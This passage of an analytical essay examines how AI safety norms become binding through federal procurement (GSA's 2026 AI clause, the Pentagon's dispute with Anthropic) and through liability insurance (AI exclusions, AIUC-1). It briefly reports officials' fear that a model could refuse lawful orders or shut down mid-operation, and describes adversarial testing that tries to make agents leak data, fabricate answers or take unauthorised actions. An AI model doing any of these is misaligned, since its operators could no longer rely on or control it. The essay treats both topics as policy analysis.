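Congress restored some of the protection in 1984, through what is now 41 U.S.C. 1707. If a procurement policy involves appropriated funds and has a significant cost for contractors, the agency must publish it in the Federal Register and take comments for at least 30 days. The policy normally cannot take effect until 60 days after publication. The section is weaker than the ordinary procedure because it does not require the agency to publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. An agency can also skip the waiting period in "urgent and compelling circumstances" and take comments afterwards, as the Pentagon did in 2015.

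Agencies can also avoid the wait by using a class deviation, which is permission to depart from the procurement regulations across a whole group of contracts. Class deviations can help contractors. The Pentagon's clause referred to whichever edition of SP 800-171 was current when the Pentagon invited bids, so NIST's third revision, in May 2024, would have changed the terms of new contracts immediately. The Pentagon used a class deviation to keep the second revision in place.

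Since 2025 the government has used deviations to rewrite the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main rulebook for buying. Agencies apply the new text before making the formal rule. According to the Commerce Department (2025), class deviations now need approval from the council that oversees the regulation, unless an agency is carrying out an executive or statutory direction specific to that agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, is following the same sequence for its own rules. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, told GSA staff that formal rulemaking with "a full notice and comment period" would follow. The memo sets no deadline for that rulemaking, and each deviation stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation.

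A costly class deviation closely resembles the "procurement policy" that section 1707 covers. A contractor could argue this in court, but it would be suing the government, its own customer.

### OMB's memos and the first draft of GSA's AI clause

GSA's AI clause, which went through this system in 2026, originated in instructions from the White House. In 2024 the Biden administration's OMB issued M-24-18, a memo on buying AI responsibly. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025, little more than six months later, with M-25-22, which tells agencies to favour American AI, protect government data and avoid dependence on one vendor. A companion memo, M-25-21, covers agencies' own use of AI and requires them to assess the impact of high-risk systems.

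In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued a memo, M-26-04, on how to apply the principles, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies.

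GSA released its draft clause, 552.239-7001, on March 6. It planned to add the clause through a refresh of its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which any agency can order. A refresh can change all of those contracts at once, so one clause can reach many companies within weeks. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that GSA was using the Schedule's own comment process instead of notice-and-comment rulemaking. Companies had two weeks to respond, until March 20. GSA then postponed the rollout and extended the deadline to April 3.

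The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company that made the model, though the contractor would not have had to retrain the model. A chatbot vendor that sold another company's model would have been responsible for making sure that company complied.

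GSA's draft also turned OMB's instruction to favour American AI into a ban on foreign AI systems and any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. CGP (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the ban overly broad. It noted that even American companies use global cloud services, foreign developers and open-source code from international communities.

The clause would also have required contractors to supply, on request, existing documentation "consistent with NIST AI Risk Management Framework guidelines". That is a light duty, but it would have made a voluntary framework part of the terms of a federal contract, where a false statement about it could lead to a lawsuit.

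### The June redraft and the final clause

GSA published a second draft in the Federal Register on June 17. It held a public listening session on July 14 and accepted comments from contractors until August 3 (Robles, 2026, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). Contractors therefore had 47 days to comment instead of the original 14.

The redraft dropped the sweeping licence for any lawful purpose. It also capped what a contractor would owe if the government terminated the contract, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It replaced the outright ban on foreign AI with a duty to reduce the risk of foreign control, and classified suppliers as developers, operators, integrators or service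 providers, according to PubKGroup's summary. The duties still applied down the entire supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) warned that they would reach companies with no direct contract with the government.

Even after GSA revised the clause, the large suppliers Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

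GSA issued the final text as a class deviation on September 28. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers could use it immediately and had to use it from October 19. GSA had received more than 75 comments over the summer and accepted several.

| Subject | March draft | June redraft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | Licence for "any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals under a vendor's own policies | Sweeping licence removed | The clause overrides vendor terms that conflict with it |
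| Foreign AI | Foreign systems and components banned | Duty to reduce the risk of foreign control | Foreign-control terms need not flow down to fully open models or open-source components |
| "Unbiased AI principles" | Commercial efforts to follow them | Kept | Mostly removed; "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Suppliers covered | Any "service provider" | Four named roles | Subcontractors that handle government data and do certain AI tasks |
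| Termination for cause | Vendor pays reasonable decommissioning costs; no notice or cure period in the clause | Written notice, a chance to cure and a cap on costs | Costs capped at 25 percent of the affected order |

NIST's influence is easiest to miss in the row on suppliers. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists four tasks that trigger the flow-down: AI design, AI development, AI deployment, and operation and monitoring. An appendix to NIST's AI framework uses the same names to describe who does what in the life of an AI system. NIST wrote those descriptions to help organisations divide up responsibility, and GSA now uses them to decide which suppliers have legal duties.

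Parts of the clause are ordinary safety requirements. Contractors must tell the government within seven days if a change to a model materially weakens its safety guardrails, and the government can run its own automated tests for safety and truthfulness. These terms are useful, and a buyer is well placed to demand them.

The political terms are harder to judge. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah'*, reports that Jessica Tillipman, who directs government procurement law studies at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to unbiased AI principles with "Hallelujah". But contractors must still supply documents about those principles on request, and the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of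 the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though with less room than in earlier drafts.

At least one change in the final text also left contractors worse off. The June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the contractor fixed its performance problems. Under the final clause, the government can suspend use "at any time". Nobody outside GSA could comment on that wording before it took effect.

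Even so, the procedure was better than the label "class deviation" suggests. GSA published the June draft in the Federal Register, took comments for longer than section 1707 requires, and waited 124 days before making the clause mandatory. The March plan would have included none of these steps. The change came from pressure by contractors, who had lawyers and a direct financial interest. The people whom an agency's chatbot may mislead had much less influence.

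The clause is now in force. GSA set November 6 as the date for adding it to the Schedule contracts, but has given no date for the formal rulemaking. The clause may spread beyond government. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy its structure, in which the vendor gives notice of a new model and lets the buyer test it before retiring the old one.

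### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government buyer can also use its power to remove a safety norm. Anthropic's usage policy is a voluntary norm. The company had loosened it for national security customers but still prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon had accepted those limits for a time. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement worth up to $200 million, and Claude also ran on classified networks inside Palantir's software. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo. According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. It also told officials to choose models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

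Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day the Pentagon announced it was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it by email a day later. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

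The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or manipulate a system. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers the same kind of risk from "any person". Congress had mainly foreign suppliers in mind, but Anthropic is an American company that had told the Pentagon openly what it would not allow.

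#### The rulings

In San Francisco, District Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on March 26. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war. The two decisions excluded Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could not use Claude on Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

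Judge Lin made a final ruling for Anthropic in August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the government's actions, including a ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, "even if unrelated to the military", and describes the government's record supporting them as "slim". Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down the designation under the first statute and blocked both the government-wide ban and the contractor ban, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

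By contrast, the appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and the judges disagreed partly over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

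The ruling also matters for due process. The 2018 Act normally gives a supplier notice and 30 days to respond before an agency excludes it, but an agency can postpone this step for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic had no such opportunity. In its October 13 petition for rehearing, it argued that Hegseth had skipped a step Congress required. It also said that the majority's reading gave officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

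The urgency is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. The Pentagon had negotiated for weeks, then gave itself up to 180 days to remove the product, and was reportedly still using Claude in operations in Iran. A dependent customer may well need months to replace a system, but the Pentagon could probably also have taken 30 days to hear from the supplier.

The petition was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

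Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but other federal buyers have kept working with the company. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that GSA announced an expanded agreement on October 27 that gives agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude. In practice, "any lawful use" is binding for defence work, where the best-known company to refuse it lost the whole market, but a vendor can refuse it and still sell elsewhere in government.

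#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. The agreement allowed "any lawful use" and cited existing law and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and intelligence work. OpenAI said the contract tied those references to the laws and policies "as they exist today", but did not publish the full text.

Employees at OpenAI and Google protested, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On March 2 Altman posted amendments to the deal on X. Under the new wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted the original deal had been rushed.

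Anthropic and OpenAI objected to similar uses, but Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits that the Pentagon interprets, at least initially. Tillipman also thinks the word "intentionally" could make the prohibition on surveillance ineffective. If analysts use the model for a broader task and it incidentally produces information about particular Americans, the Pentagon could say it had not intended any surveillance.

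OpenAI's best protection may be technical, since it runs the model on its own cloud, controls the safety filters and has staff with security clearances involved in the work. A filter can stop a prohibited use before it happens, which a contract cannot do. But the contract doesn't make clear what happens if the filter blocks something lawful, and under Hegseth's memo, such limits are a reason to choose another vendor.

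### The argument over regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this way of governing military AI "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate". A contract binds only the parties that signed it, so a limit that one company negotiates no longer applies when the Pentagon switches to a competitor. Congress did not vote on the terms, and the public often cannot read them. Many of these deals also appear to be "other transactions", flexible agreements outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation in which the two sides negotiate even the procedure for resolving disputes.

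Enforcement is weak as well. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim money later. A court might decide months or years later that the military should not have used a model in a certain way, but ending the contract would not undo that use. The company may also be unable to end the contract, since officials reportedly planned to use government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts, rather than contracts, to settle questions about surveillance and lethal force.

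The government opposes vendor limits partly because officials fear that a model will refuse an order or shut down during an operation. Judge Katsas called this a "deeply sobering prospect", and at the hearing in May Judge Neomi Rao described the technology as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Commanders have good reason not to rely on a system if they can't predict what it will refuse to do.

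Officials also argue from democratic accountability, since voters can remove a President but have no say over Anthropic's board. After the April ruling, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a company that becomes part of military systems and keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

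This is a good reply to anyone who wants AI companies to set the rules of war, but a weaker one to Tillipman, who wants Congress to set them. Hegseth also wrote his memo without a vote in Congress, and voters mostly cannot see the agreements that contain the resulting terms, so showing that a company's veto is undemocratic does not show that these contracts are democratic.

A buyer is generally entitled to choose its terms, but that principle justifies only some of what the government did. The Pentagon was entitled to insist on "any lawful use", and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could have let the agreement end and bought from OpenAI. Barring other contractors from all dealings with Anthropic went further, because it covered business in which the Pentagon was not the buyer. Judge Lin blocked that order. The designation that survived in Washington is narrower, but it still lets the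 Pentagon control which AI its contractors use for its work. Other vendors now know what may happen if they keep a limit that the Pentagon dislikes.

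## How insurance conditions become safety requirements

Insurers can make a safety standard hard to refuse without government help. A company that buys liability insurance, which pays when the company has to compensate someone it has harmed, must accept the insurer's terms, and these can include a standard that no law requires. The company can go without insurance, but that may not be practical if its customers or lenders demand proof of it.

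### The four levers

A company applying for insurance describes its business and safeguards on a form, and an underwriter, who decides which risks the insurer accepts, can reject the application. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. If an underwriter asks whether the applicant follows NIST's AI framework, a company that had ignored the framework has a reason to read it.

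Insurers can also use price to encourage safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how insurers of American nuclear plants inspect each site and can add a surcharge for what they find. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of commercial property owners who installed new roofs to get better rates after premiums rose.

Insurers can also exclude a type of loss. They can use a narrow exclusion to enforce a standard, for example by refusing to pay for a break-in through software that the policyholder never updated. Because a blanket exclusion removes cover from careful and careless companies alike, it cannot enforce a standard.

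Finally, an insurer can refuse a claim or cancel the policy if the policyholder lacked the safeguards it promised. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to International Control Services, an Illinois manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to give up the policy. An answer on an insurance application can therefore matter as much as a contractor's certification to the government.

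These levers are strongest when a third party requires insurance. Mortgage lenders require fire insurance, and in 1927 Massachusetts became the first state to require car insurance. According to CSIS, the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the ships could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. AI companies mostly want liability insurance because they fear lawsuits, and the Institute for Law & AI warns in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance "likely will not work without liability".

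### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A company sells an AI agent that handles customer complaints. Independent safety testing would cost the company $120,000 a year. Its customers bring in $400,000 a year in profit, and they will leave if the company cannot show proof of insurance.

| Option | Testing | Premium | Lost profit | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the agent and buy cover | $120,000 | $80,000 | None | $200,000 |
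| Skip testing and pay a higher premium | None | $110,000 | None | $110,000 |
| Go without cover | None | None | $400,000 | $400,000 |

If the insurer only offers a discount for testing, the company skips the test, because it would spend $120,000 to save $30,000. If every insurer refuses to cover untested agents, the company pays for testing, because that option costs $200,000 and the only other option left costs $400,000.

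One rival insurer can undo this by covering untested agents for $170,000, because the company will pay that and skip the test. A requirement therefore binds only if nearly all insurers impose it, or if customers refuse cover from those that don't.

### Fire insurance and the electrical code

Advocates of AI insurance often begin with Benjamin Franklin. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit him with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis through insurance that rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist founded a company that sells AI insurance, and Trout works for it.

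The advocates' favourite example is the Philadelphia Contributionship, which Franklin helped found in 1752 and which inspected houses before covering them. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front, because the trees could get in the way of firefighters. Three years later, owners who wanted to keep their trees helped set up a rival insurer, so even here refusing the condition was a real option.

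Electrical safety is a better example of a voluntary norm becoming binding. In 1893 insurers sent William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to assess the fire risk from the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The next year he opened a testing laboratory with insurers' money, and it became Underwriters Laboratories in 1901. It tested electrical products and published lists of those that passed. Insurers' inspectors looked for listed products, so manufacturers had a reason to submit theirs.

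A separate effort produced the rules for installing wiring. By 1896 the United States had five competing codes. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers combined them into one draft, sent it to about 1,200 people for comment, and published the National Electrical Code in 1897. The National Fire Protection Association, which fire underwriters had founded in 1896, took over the code in 1911. State and local governments later adopted it into law. CSIS adds that insurers still grade how strictly each community enforces its building codes, and base their prices on those grades.

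This history shows that a private standard can become a public rule with broad support, but fire insurers had a much easier job than AI insurers do. Fires were common, so insurers had plenty of claims to learn from, and a laboratory could burn the same type of cable many times and get similar results. Governments reduced the insurers' control over time. The federal workplace safety agency has recognised competing laboratories since 1988, so a manufacturer that distrusts Underwriters Laboratories can use another one.

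### Insurers' retreat from AI

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid AI-related claims by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons's *Arising Out of AI?* (2026). That began to change in January 2026, when the data company Verisk introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Verisk writes standard policy wording for American insurers, and the law firm Cohen Seglias estimates in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* that about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies are based on its forms.

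The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can create content or responses. A builder who used AI for one estimate could lose coverage for a later claim on that project if the estimate contributed to the claim.

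Insurers have quickly sought permission to use AI exclusions. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state filing records for generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none a year earlier. Of these, 2,369 were in force. CSIS cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over four-fifths of the AI exclusions that large insurers' subsidiaries requested.

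It is much less clear how many customers have lost cover. The headline of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, goes beyond the evidence, because it is based on a count of filings and an insurer may never use what it files. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its exclusion. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

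AI-related lawsuits rose 978 percent from 2021 to 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher quoted in Insurance Journal. CSIS traces that figure to Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance in partnership with Gallagher's reinsurance arm. The rise may be real, but the figure warrants caution because both companies benefit when customers worry about lawsuits.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has written a still broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI and claims about the customer's own AI policies and procedures. The law firm Haynes Boone advises buyers that they can negotiate such wording, though a large company with a good broker will find that easier than a small one.

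CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States and says it is "regulating by withdrawal". The first claim is premature while nobody knows how many policies contain AI exclusions. The second points to a weakness in using insurance to enforce safety norms, because blanket exclusions may persuade a company to use less AI but give it no reason to follow NIST's framework or any other safety standard. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that insurers instead make sound AI risk management a condition of cover.

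### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

A small market does offer that exchange. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI system performs below an agreed level. Armilla, which sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million per customer for errors such as false outputs. AXA XL covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. These products do not replace ordinary business cover, and Trades Coverage found no standalone product from state-licensed insurers that would restore what contractors lose.

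The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the San Francisco start-up that Dattani and Kvist founded, has made the clearest attempt to tie insurance cover to a safety standard. It launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. AIUC's auditor, Schellman, says AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

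AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and data privacy. Testers try to make an agent leak data, invent answers or take actions its owner has not authorised. An outside auditor checks the company's evidence once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests every quarter. This makes AIUC-1 more concrete than ISO/IEC 42001, which certifies how a company manages AI. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the company chooses what to certify.

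AIUC says it ties the price and availability of cover directly to audit results (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*, 2025). In one public example, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, passed a certification with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and then became the first to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. This shows that a company can use the standard to get cover, but not that certified agents cause less harm or that a company without the certificate would have trouble buying insurance.

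Evidence of demand from customers is also thin. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends AIUC-1 to companies whose customers want proof of AI governance, but it helped develop the standard. Zeltser, a security executive, thinks demand from buyers would be the best reason to get certified, but doesn't assume that every company faces it. AIUC-1 is still only advice for most companies, though it carries a financial cost for those that want insurance linked to it.

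Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. How much they would hurt depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Insurtech Insights reports that ElevenLabs says its certification allowed "leading insurers" to underwrite the cover, so other companies may carry some of the risk.

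AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. In its *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities) in July 2026, AIUC wrote that certificates should never replace the judgment of institutions and their supervisors.

### Do insurers regulate well?

Legal scholars were debating whether insurers could act as safety regulators long before AI companies needed insurance. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) makes the optimistic case. It compares insurers to regulators because both have to estimate harm and decide which safety measures are worth having. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it also saves money by preventing accidents, because it pays fewer claims. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal government did, and later lobbied for mandatory airbags.

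Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do sometimes reduce harm, but less often than the optimists suggest. Insurers compete for customers, and customers dislike inspections. If an insurer pays for research into better safeguards, its rivals may also copy the results for free.

Both sides must account for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout adds that a liability insurer can reduce its losses either by preventing harm or by making harm harder to prove in court. For example, some insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused on coaching them to avoid lawsuits.

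Evidence from car insurance supports Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument that insurers can reduce risk. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer while monitored. But a device in a car can record speed and braking cheaply, whereas insurers have no such device for a company's AI safety practices.

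### The evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, because it also covers complex software that underwriters cannot easily inspect. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), a team led by Sasha Romanosky of the research organisation RAND collected more than 100 policies that insurers had filed with state regulators. They compared the cover, application questions and pricing formulas. Many insurers used simple flat rates, and others adjusted the price for the customer's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas took account of the customer's security controls. The study did not measure whether the insurers' customers suffered fewer attacks.

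The broker Marsh McLennan studied cyberattacks in 2023 by matching customers' answers on security questionnaires with its claims data. Companies that had hardened their systems, for example by changing insecure default settings, were nearly six times less likely to suffer a cyber incident. Companies that used multi-factor login, which insurers had demanded most insistently, were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer one. These are correlations, and companies that harden their systems may be better run in other ways, but they suggest that insurers can insist on a popular safeguard before they know how well it works.

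*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) concludes that insurers' efforts to reduce cyber risk were largely ineffective. It describes long questionnaires that missed how a company had configured its safeguards, and underwriters who avoided closer inspection for fear of losing customers. Lawyers whom insurers hired after an attack sometimes kept technical findings out of the record because a plaintiff might use them, which also deprived insurers of the data they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

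Trout is more positive, citing loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4 percent. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers had priced the risk fairly well, but also says that the usual target is 40 to 60 percent and that a lower ratio suggests overcharging. Claims surged in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic. Schwarcz and Wolff say ransomware claims began to jump in 2019, before the pandemic, and that insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

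Profit is a poor measure of safety. As Trout concedes, an insurer can charge the right amount overall while giving each customer almost no reward for improving. Insurers did help spread some controls, and Tech Policy Press links their worries to the wider use of multi-factor login. But none of this evidence compares similar companies with and without insurance, so it doesn't show whether cyber insurance reduced the number of attacks. Abraham and Schwarcz have the stronger argument so far. An insurer can require a safeguard without making its customers much safer.

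AI will probably be even harder. Schwarcz and Wolff note that companies don't have to report many AI incidents, and that experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. Underwriters may not even be able to examine the model. CSIS cites an analysis in which Gallagher's reinsurance arm found that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk" when developers restrict access to their strongest models.

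### Why catastrophic losses fit badly

Insurance works by pooling many risks that are unlikely to go wrong together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1 percent chance every year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects to pay 10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $100 million. If the losses are independent, their standard deviation is:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $10 million

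The insurer will therefore almost never pay more than about $130 million in a year. Now suppose all the companies use the same AI model and the losses come from a single fault in it. The expected payment is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year, which few insurers could survive. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that causes "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

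This is one reason developers cannot buy enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

The financial incentive to be careful also stops growing once losses reach a certain size. An essay in Noema argues that, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, a developer facing a disaster large enough to bankrupt it has no financial reason to care how much larger the disaster gets. The insurer's incentive stops growing even earlier, at the policy limit. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $300 million has little financial reason to care whether an accident causes $1 billion or $100 billion in damage.

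Congress dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plant operators to carry insurance and added government support for larger losses. Trout wants a law requiring frontier developers to buy insurance with high limits for specified catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that they own together. The law would bar them from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurance subsidiary owned by the company it insures. CSIS thinks the nuclear comparison has limits, because there were only about a hundred reactors at known sites, while businesses have built AI into millions of processes. That objection is weaker against Trout's plan, which would cover only a handful of developers. Elected legislators would also write the requirement, which is not the case for ordinary insurance conditions.

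### Who checks the insurers

In 1945 Congress left the regulation of insurance mainly to the states. A state-licensed insurer generally has to file its policy forms and rates with the state's regulator. Some states must approve a filing before the insurer uses it, while others let the insurer use it immediately but may object later. Commercial policies usually get a lighter review than home or car insurance because legislators assume businesses can protect their own interests.

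Regulators check that rates are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and that forms are not misleading or contrary to law. They don't normally consider whether a state would be better off if insurers covered AI. The public can read many filings online, but a regulator can usually approve a form without inviting comment. Voters elect the insurance commissioner in 11 states, and elsewhere the governor or another official usually appoints the commissioner. So the AI exclusions went through public offices, but few voters would have known.

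Verisk made one multistate filing (PropertyCasualty360, 2025), and many insurers can adopt the same wording. Federal antitrust law largely exempts state-regulated insurance, which helps insurers share forms, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), states accused insurers of using boycotts to force changes in the industry's standard liability forms, and the Supreme Court let part of the case go ahead.

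Regulators scrutinise much specialist cover less closely. Surplus-lines insurers sell policies for unusual risks without a licence in the buyer's state, usually after a broker has failed to find cover from licensed companies. States generally do not review these insurers' policy forms or rates, and customers normally have no state guarantee fund to pay their claims if the insurer fails. In *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*, Sellers (2026) reports that Justin Camara, who runs the US business of the specialist insurer CFC, thinks the limits of state regulation are pushing more AI risk into this market. If he is right, the policies most likely to contain detailed AI safety conditions will often be those that regulators review least.

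The reasons for a refusal are even harder to find out. AIUC publishes the requirements of AIUC-1, but insurers generally treat their rules for accepting commercial customers as trade secrets. A company refused AI cover has no general right to insurance or to an independent appeal. It can complain to the state regulator, which may act if the insurer broke a specific rule, such as a ban on unfair discrimination. More often it will try another insurer or set up a captive, an insurer that it owns. States run last-resort schemes for some drivers and homeowners, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

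Existing customers are better protected. Many states require insurers to give notice before declining to renew a business policy, and customers can sue if an insurer rejects their claim. Judges usually read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, and the scope of "arising out of" generative AI is open to dispute. As of July 2026, no leading case had settled how courts will read the new exclusions.

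### When officials press insurers

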